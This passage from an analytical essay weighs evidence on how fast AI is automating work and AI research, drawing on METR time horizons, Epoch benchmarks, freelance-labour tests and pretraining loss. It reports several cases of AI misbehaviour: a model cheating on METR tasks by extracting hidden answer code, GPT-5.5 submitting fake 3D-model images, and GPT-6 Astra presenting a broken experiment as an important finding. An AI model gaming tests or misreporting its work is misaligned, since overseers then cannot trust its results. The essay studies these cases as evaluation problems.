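Proponents also argue that AI can speed up its own adoption, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. A capable agent could read a firm's documents, connect its old software and teach its staff. An agent that could do a whole remote job might require no more reorganisation than a new employee does. New firms built around AI could also take customers from older firms that were slow to change. Davidson nonetheless expected adoption across the economy to take about ten years. The argument is much stronger for software companies than for courts or air traffic control, where laws and the need for many parties to agree cause the delay.

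The most important reply for the pivotal-century thesis is that slow diffusion would not make the world safe. *AI is not normal technology*, from May 2026, accepts that the labour market may change slowly but argues that this does not make AI normal. An AI company can automate its own research while most offices carry on as before, and an army or a terrorist group can use AI to do lasting harm without the whole economy being transformed first.

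This reply is stronger because, as Jones points out, weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, since damage to one link can be enough to break the chain. AI has to improve nearly every task in the economy to make everyone rich, but someone could cause a disaster by using it against a single bank network or virology laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor propose strengthening those links first, but they concede that the American government has so far done little to do so.

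## Whether task lengths and benchmark scores show that full automation is near

In Jones's formula, most of the gain from automation comes when AI takes over the last tasks. People who expect that within a few years usually cite a METR chart of how long a software task AI models can finish on their own. GPT-4, from 2023, could do about four minutes' worth of work, and the best models of late 2026 can do about a working week's worth.

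### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long its tasks take people by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt them as quickly as they can, with roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person took an hour and another took four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

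An agent then attempts every task six times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a logistic curve to them, which runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. If k is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of h. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, reported about the same ratio from METR's early results. With k at 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on three-hour tasks, 90% of the time on 80-minute tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes.

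The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, and agents typically finish several times faster than people do. METR also counts work as a single task only if it can't easily be divided. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as one-hour tasks, while debugging a complicated system can be one long task because each repair exposes new faults.

### From seven months to four

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the best models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with OpenAI's o3 reaching about 110 minutes. They noted that the trend might have sped up since 2024, and calculated that, if the results carried over to real software work, AI could do many month-long tasks within five years.

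The trend had sped up. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its task set, raising the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, with later corrections, METR's data since 2023 give a doubling time of about 129 days, with a 95% interval from 104 to 158 days. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that reinforcement learning had driven the faster pace, and that this boost would fade once such training took up a sizeable part of developers' computing budgets.

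The models soon became too capable for the tasks to measure well. Cotra, who now works at METR, did not take literally the February figure of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, because the set had few very long tasks and METR had often guessed their lengths. In May METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how cheating was counted. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted these attempts as failures, as it usually does, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-run trend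 that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

METR published its latest results, from a new set of tasks, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of these tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and others are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The predicted slowdown has therefore not come yet.

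METR reported in the same update that it had asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### When a model could do a month's work

A working month is about 167 hours. The horizon would have to grow about 14-fold to reach that from 12 hours, which takes log₂(167 ÷ 12), or about 3.8, doublings. That would take about 15 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and about 27 months if it doubles every seven. The date depends heavily on the starting point and on how reliable the model has to be.

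| Starting point | Doublings to 167 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, February 2026 | 3.8 | May 2027 | May 2028 |
| 5.3 hours, the low end for Opus 4.6 | 5.0 | October 2027 | January 2029 |
| 66 hours, the high end for Opus 4.6 | 1.3 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
| 12 hours, but with 80% success | 5.8 | January 2028 | mid-2029 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 2.1 | July 2027 | early 2028 |

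The November result makes the 66-hour estimate look much too high, since from that starting point models would by now have passed a month at either growth rate. The result fits the 12-hour estimate well, because nine months of growth from 12 hours would give 57 hours at the faster rate and 29 at the slower one, and a working week lies between them. This is only a rough check, because METR changed the tasks in the meantime.

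Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the figures in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow. At the faster rate, an error of that size shifts the date by about five months. Accounting for people who failed a task raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, while METR (2026) estimated that allowing for noise in the task lengths might lower those of the best models by about 30%. The trend itself could be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are. Outsiders don't have the data to check whether this happened.

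A more basic problem is that nobody knows whether each doubling is equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which reanalyses METR's data on 228 tasks, finds that equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty. Going from a week to a month might therefore be easier or harder for a model than going from one hour to four. METR fits an exponential trend because it matches past data better than the alternatives do. That is a good reason to use the trend to forecast a year or two ahead, but a weaker reason to use it for a decade.

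### A second measure of progress

The research group Epoch AI bases its Epoch Capabilities Index on benchmark scores, not task lengths. The index combines more than fifty benchmarks and gives more credit for success on harder ones, so it can still distinguish between models after they have mastered any one test.

According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the acceleration was 90% and began in April 2024. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons from October 2024.

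GPT-4 scored 122 in March 2023, and by November 2026 the record was 174, with Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at the top, according to Globaia. o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024, and growth of 14 points a year from there would give 167, so the record was about half a year ahead of that trend. Small differences mean little because Epoch recalculates scores as new results come in. For example, Fable 5.1 scored 164 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and 166 in Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

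A single overall score can also obscure a model's strengths and weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Fable 5.1 overall, but when Lee scored mathematics and software separately, Astra set a record in mathematics and was three points behind Fable in software.

The index and METR's chart support each other less than they seem to, because both rely largely on tasks that a computer can mark, and developers can use such tasks for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures and found it in three. The exception was WeirdML, a test in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch suggested that developers had not trained their models for such conditions, though it also had too little early data to be sure. If that explanation is right, part of the acceleration is specific to the kind of work developers train for.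 A score of 174 on the index also doesn't show which jobs a model can do, because the points have no meaning outside the index.

### What clean tasks leave out

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* first criticises METR's tasks as unrealistic. METR largely agrees. It designs them to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score, so that people and agents compete on equal terms. Most jobs involve dealing with other people and have no automatic score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Code can also pass every test and still be too badly organised to use, and METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole rather than with a program.

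The human times also come from people who are new to the project. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, and says that an engineer who knows the code would probably be faster. If such an engineer needed a quarter of the time, a 40-hour task would take them ten hours. For a company deciding whether to replace its own staff, AI would then be about two doublings behind where the chart puts it, or eight months at the faster rate. A company that would otherwise hire a freelancer can use the chart without this adjustment.

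An agent still fails half the tasks at its 50% horizon, and repeated attempts would help with only some of them. METR found that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the mixed third. If each attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one success. Someone must also recognise the successful attempt, which is easy when a program can test it but hard when the product is a strategy.

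METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend to the 50% horizon, as the 80% horizon has. If so, unreliability would only delay automation. With k at 1, a model's success rate on a task would rise from 50% to 99% after log₂(99), or about 6.6, doublings of the horizon. That would take a little over two years at the faster rate and nearly four at the slower one.

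METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that in the first half of the year, agents inside the AI companies could complete projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided the results were easy to check. In a test called MirrorCode, agents rebuilt complex programs in another programming language without seeing the original code. Agents were much weaker at making strategic judgements or anticipating an opponent. By then the length of a task had become a poor guide to whether an agent could do it, and it mattered more how easily the agent could check its own work.

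### Freelance projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can do work that customers have paid for. Its 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, came from 358 freelancers in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Human graders compare each AI result with what a professional delivered, according to The Decoder. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

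Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, when the best agent managed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. In July 2026, Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic announced that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, or about 99 projects.

Part of this rise came from how the models were run. For the July results, a second agent acted as a demanding customer, inspecting the files and sending the work back for correction until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The limit was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models, according to the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (2026), in *AI打工大排行*. An employer could use the same methods, so the score still reflects what AI can deliver, but it is less useful for measuring how fast the models themselves improve.

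The July results also count against reading METR's chart as a forecast for all work, because the time a person needed for these projects did not predict whether AI would fail. The projects also needed human graders. When the Center for AI Safety tried AI graders, they overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one case the center cited, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, which a grader could discover only by opening the 3D model itself. An agent that can't reliably judge finished work will also have trouble correcting its own.

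Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded the models by the standards Epoch applies to employees, with 100% meaning that Epoch could hand the task over. In October the best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues count that as failure because they would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it. The models may have met the easier requirements first, so most of the difficulty could lie in the remaining 35%.

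In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented this as an important finding about what the models could do. A program checking the experiment would have accepted it as complete, and only someone who understood its purpose would have seen that it was useless.

In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six models, including the two at the top of the capabilities index, had again failed to meet the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The two are roughly level on the index, so it did not reflect a large difference in how useful they were to Epoch. But 82% is well above any model's score a few weeks earlier. Epoch had already removed basic chart-making from the test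 because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. The staff now partly automate that step.

Running a business is messier still, since nobody divides the work into tasks beforehand. In 2025 Anthropic let an earlier Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month, a trial it called Project Vend. Claude could find suppliers and answer customers, but it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let people talk it into discounts, and lost money. Each decision was easy on its own, but keeping to a sensible policy was hard while customers tried to change it. The trial shows what can go wrong, but it is weaker evidence of what AI can do now, because that model was several generations behind today's.

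Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, gave Fable 5.2 much more ambitious assignments, including starting a profitable business and doing original academic research. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, concludes that it is "almost" AGI, using AGI to mean AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He thinks it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He says these gaps are harder to describe now that they no longer come from simple errors or made-up facts.

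### Problems that nobody had solved

Some people attribute these gaps to a lack of original insight, saying that language models only recombine what others have written. Unsolved mathematics problems are a good test of this claim because no text contains their answers. GPT-6 Astra had already helped to solve long-standing problems when OpenAI released it, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

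Much larger results followed in the autumn. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Later that month AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve. In November AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s and an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question. The Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, was proved with AI the same month.

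These results are established. Computers have checked every step of the proofs for the refutation and for VP ≠ VNP. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, but this does not affect the others.

They refute the general claim that models lack original insight. The clearest case is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Computer scientists had assumed the hypothesis in many of their results, so a system that only repeated its sources would have repeated the assumption. Anthropic reports in its paper on the refutation that its model found the central algorithm without human input. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast method, sought for decades, for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, and they credited AI with all the main ideas. The ability may extend beyond mathematics, since Mowshowitz (2026) reports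 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

Models can produce ideas that no person has had and still be bad at picking out which ideas matter when there is no quick way to check. Mowshowitz wrote in October that OpenAI's model had about 4,000 problems to work on, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. That is an impressive result in mathematics, where a failed attempt wastes only computing time and a reader or a proof checker can identify the successes. A research director who was right 9% of the time about which expensive experiment to run would do much worse. People had also already decided that these problems were worth solving. When METR's staff asked models for new tests of AI, the models had to choose what was worth measuring, and they produced nothing useful.

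### How the gap would close

METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but at very different levels. It expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for some messy kind of work is a hundred times shorter than for software, and both double every four months, the messy work stays 6.6 doublings behind, or about 27 months. If both double every seven months, the delay is nearly four years. The delay would not shrink in either case, but messy work would still reach each level a few years after software did.

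For the delay to shrink, agents would have to improve faster at messy work than at clean work. The Remote Labor Index gives some sign of this. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the best agent's odds of completing a project rose from about 1:39 to 7:10, a 27-fold increase. In METR's formula with k at 1, the odds of success on a given task rise in proportion to the horizon, so a horizon that doubled every four months would have raised those odds only about ninefold over the same period. But the freelance agents also got larger budgets and a second agent to check their work, and the first score rested on only six projects. The comparison would be much stronger if someone ran the old and new models with the same tools and budget on projects that no developer had seen.

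METR could also score the same runs both with a program and with experts who judge the whole result. If the two scores moved closer together from one generation of models to the next, models would be learning to do good work as well as to pass tests. At Epoch, the sign would be that staff hand over to models tasks that need judgement, such as planning an experiment, and no longer check every result.

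The November evaluation found no useful AI-designed tests, which makes it the simplest baseline for checking whether models' judgement is catching up with their performance on clean work. If METR's staff start using some AI-designed tests before models can do a month of software work, which the trend puts between mid-2027 and mid-2028, judgement is catching up. If models reach that point and staff still use none, the gap will have widened, and the length of the tasks models can finish will be an even worse guide to how soon they can run research by themselves.

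## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The newer case for a pivotal century assumes that AI is already speeding up AI research or soon will, which it could do long before it can run research by itself. AI companies have the best data on this but publish little of it. One of the fullest accounts is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in June 2026.

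### What Anthropic measured

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, or accepted into its main codebase, up from a few percent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark call the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The count does exclude code that engineers rejected. According to METR's *Notes*, maintainers of open-source projects would have rejected about half of the changes by recent AI agents that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

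In March Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Favaro and Clark expect the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already concluded that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing, and partly because such questions are hard to answer accurately.

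Anthropic also gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The gain depends on how inefficient the original code is, so real training runs will not become 52 times as fast. Comparing the models is more useful, and shows that Claude has become much better at pursuing a goal someone else has set.

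To test Claude's judgement, Anthropic reviewed sessions in which researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

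The 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If both rates held generally, Claude would beat researchers overall only if they chose badly more than two thirds of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, since both models faced the same moments.

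Agents have also carried out a whole project for Anthropic, on how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

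### What happened when METR timed developers

METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 that shows why survey answers need checking. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed AI had cut it by 20%.

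These developers therefore overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated theirs by the same factor, their fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic's staff used much better models on different work.

METR (2026) reported in February that developers who returned from its first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took about 4% less. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers would not take part if it meant working without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it.

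This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and doesn't speed up the rest. If the developer submits only the second kind, the trial will show no gain. So the first trial is good evidence about early-2025 tools used by experts on familiar code, but the follow-up is weak evidence of how much faster developers had become a year later.

### Why research speeds up less than coding

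Even an accurate measure of how much AI speeds up coding would not show how much it speeds up research, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a project takes ten days, five for writing code and five for choosing experiments, waiting for them and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, the coding takes 1.25 days and the whole project takes 6.25, which is 1.6 times as fast. The five days that AI doesn't shorten limit the overall speedup, an effect computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

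| Share of the work that is coding | Coding 4 times as fast | Coding 8 times as fast | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.6 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 75% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times | 4 times |

Anthropic has already reached this limit. Its engineers now produce so much code that reviewing it has become a bottleneck, and its staff have more new ideas and projects than they can pursue.

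The table assumes that each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code. If that were true and coding were half the work, researchers could at most double their output, so they could not merge eight times as much code. They must be writing more code for each piece of research. Some of the extra code probably replaces other work, for example when a researcher builds a tool to analyse results instead of reading through them. METR's estimate of a 2.8-fold gain for researchers allows for such replacement. It is the square root of eight, the result a standard economic formula gives for eight times as much code if coding and everything else have equal weight.

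Some of the extra code is also worth less. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would not have done it otherwise, so it presumably valued the fixes at less than four years of an engineer's time.

After Mythos Preview appeared, Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much.

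### Choosing the experiments

The half of the project that isn't coding will take less time if AI also chooses better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill separately from programming. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second agent, the same for every model, writes and runs the code. The eight tasks include choosing training data and fine-tuning models. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and gave them the same coding agent and the same limit of 40 hours on one chip. They judged the models against the best human attempt at each task.

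A model scores 2 if it matches the expert's result with half the computing time. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it could match the expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. It cost about $280 per attempt, compared with about $9,100 for an expert. The best models' scores have doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

The quality of the final results has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no such acceleration. Models now match a good human result much sooner, but their lead over that result at the end of the 40 hours is growing far more slowly. The slower trend may matter more to an AI company, which wants better results than its experts can already get.

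The tasks are also unusually easy to check. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The scoring method had not been hidden from the experts, and four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop.

No model invented a new method in any of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified, and neither did the human experts. They mostly combined published methods, and modified a published method in 8% of cases. The test therefore can't show whether people or models would be better at inventing something. It also leaves out the choice of which problem to study. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) addresses that choice by asking models which of two AI safety proposals is better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for human researchers.

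When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that skill at work on one chip with quick feedback grows at the same rate as skill at a company's largest experiments.

### A measure of what research produces

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct next word a probability of 50%, its loss on that word is 0.69. At 60%, the loss is 0.51. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale.

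In November 2026, Pachocki published these measurements for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, using a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to 13 of them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the probability a model gives to the correct continuation was rising by about 2% a year and is now rising by about 17% a year.

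Loss is a better measure of research output than lines of code because a company can merge eight times as much code without improving its models. To lower the loss on text a model hasn't seen, the company has to train a better predictor. The loss also reflects every step of the work, so a shortage of reviewers or chips that held research back would slow its decline. The loss curve normally flattens because each further improvement takes a larger multiple of computing power. A sudden steepening therefore means something important changed, but the curve alone cannot show whether the cause was AI help, human research or more compute.

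In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on AI help. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then also use computing power it had previously been unable to use. Mowshowitz (2026) likewise notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was barely better on perplexity than GPT-4, from almost three years earlier.

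The preceding stall makes the recovery look more dramatic. Together, the two slopes imply that the loss has fallen by roughly 0.05 a year on average since 2022. The recent pace is about three times that average, rather than seven times.

The timing also fits gw's explanation. If the March model took three or four months to train, OpenAI had settled most of its design by the end of 2025, when programmers were just beginning to find that agents could finish substantial projects. AI help could explain more of the later gains, up to GPT-6.2 in November.

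Better data could be another cause. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. Greenblatt has pointed out that automated researchers could do much of this work, because they can train models on different data and see what helps. If better data explains part of OpenAI's gain, either people or AI could have found that data.

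Part of the pattern could also be measurement error. OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen text to test on, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that this or something similar produced the curve's shape. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, it also changed how its models divide text into pieces. If it did not correct for this, the earlier slope could be wrong, but a change in 2024 would not by itself cause a break in 2026.

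Loss also doesn't measure what models learn after pretraining. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Epoch's capability index. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress.

In 2026 the two measures disagreed in the opposite direction, with loss breaking from its trend while the capability indices stayed on theirs. METR hypothesised in a note of 5 December that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use a longer answer, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Whatever the reason, the indices provide no evidence that OpenAI's research as a whole has become seven times as fast.

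From late 2025, Anthropic's models improved on the capabilities index about twice as fast as before. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that coding agents were the cause. Improvement in OpenAI's models had sped up by about the same factor in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and agents were not yet good enough to help much. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

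METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence that outsiders cannot see. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Even people who had seen that evidence could interpret much of it in several plausible ways. On 4 December Anthropic did release its own loss curve, in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. To tell the explanations apart, outsiders would also need to know how much compute each model took to train and how much of the research behind it AI had done.

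### Whether computing power is the limit

Favaro and Clark expect AI to speed up research even if it never learns to choose problems well. They argue that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and trying again, and that this progress depends mostly on how many experiments a company can run and how quickly. This is a good answer to people who think AI lacks inspiration, but it also implies that computing power matters more. An agent can write the code for a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but the company still needs chips to run them.

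TasteVal gives some evidence that thinking can replace experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think much longer between experiments, it needed less computing time to reach a given score. The gain was 1.38-fold and cost 53% more, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. Whitfill and Wu could not tell from company spending whether more labour can make up for scarce compute. On the small scale of TasteVal, it probably can to some extent.

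Researchers would not need to run an experiment if a model could predict its result. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models have closed about half the gap between simply repeating the last score and making the best prediction that random variation allows. If the present trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap around October 2030. Until then, researchers will need chips to run experiments for much of what they want to know, even on small problems.

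METR (2026) found in July that agents typically outperform people when both have small budgets but fall behind when both have large ones. If agents stopped falling behind at large budgets across AI research, a company could get better results by spending its whole research budget on agents, which many definitions would count as full automation.

Researchers could work around the shortage of chips by running small experiments if the results held for large models, and sometimes they do. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, people and AI agents compete to train a small model as fast as possible on eight chips. METR (2026) reported that by April four recent improvements had come from agents, though the ideas may already have been in their training data. Muon, an earlier method from the contest, has since helped to train large models such as Kimi K2, but Anthropic's result on weak supervisors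 did not transfer cleanly to large models.

Other methods help little until a training run is very large, which is one reason estimates of r, the returns to research effort, may be too high. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but thinks the error is small. He guesses that companies compare new methods with old ones every few months, and compute grows too little in that time to distort the comparison much. Only the companies know how they make these comparisons, and he asks them to publish the figures.

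## Whether the gains show up in the economy

AI could speed up research inside a few companies while most other work carries on as before. People who expect AI to spread quickly can point to how much customers now spend on it, while those who expect slower adoption can point to American productivity, which grew no faster over the past year than it has on average since 1947.

### What customers pay

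Anthropic had to file its accounts before selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%. Over a year, growth of 144% a quarter would multiply revenue about 35-fold, while 47% a quarter would multiply it 4.7-fold.

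AI companies more often announce run-rate revenue, which Willison (2026) explains is typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. Anthropic's rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May. In July Wiblin pointed out that a naive extrapolation would make it as large as the world economy in early 2028. Growth has already slowed, as Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates $65 billion in July and $80 billion at the end of October. At that pace, revenue would slightly more than double in a year, and Anthropic would pass $100 billion in early 2027, about half a year after Aschenbrenner expected a large technology company to do so.

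The slowdown may have had little to do with demand. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off third-quarter revenue. Anthropic also bought a lot of computing power on expensive short-term contracts, so it may have been short of chips rather than customers. Wiblin notes that the cost of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half in the months after December 2025, even though the world's supply of computing power was tripling every year.

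Customers evidently value what they buy, but $17 billion a quarter would be only about 0.2% of the American economy even if every customer were American. A product that starts from almost nothing can grow many times over before it shows in national statistics. These figures are consistent with both Narayanan and Kapoor's view and the expectation of an explosion. Revenue would distinguish between the two views only if it kept multiplying once it was large. If growth continued at the third-quarter pace, Anthropic alone would be taking in about $1.5 trillion a year by the third quarter of 2028.

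### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks the US government asks a sample of businesses whether they use AI. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that from December 2025 to early May 2026, between 17% and 20% said yes, and between 20% and 23% expected to be using it within six months.

Other measures give much higher figures. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, but 32% when firms are weighted by number of staff, because large firms use AI more. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a November 2025 survey in which about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work. These numbers are compatible because the 18% figure counts a shop with three staff as much as a bank, and an employee can use a chatbot at a firm that has never adopted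 one.

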